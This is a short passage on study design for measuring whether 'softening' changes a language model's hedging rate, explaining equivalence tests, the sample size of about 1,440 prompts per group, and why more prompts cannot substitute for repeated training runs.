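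Finding no difference does not by itself show that softening has no effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a limit fixed in advance. If the true hedging rate is 30% with and without softening, each group needs about 1,440 prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a change of more than five percentage points in either direction.

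More prompts cannot make up for too few training runs. Two models trained on identical data in a different order may hedge at different rates. With one run per group, a large set of prompts could precisely measure that chance difference.
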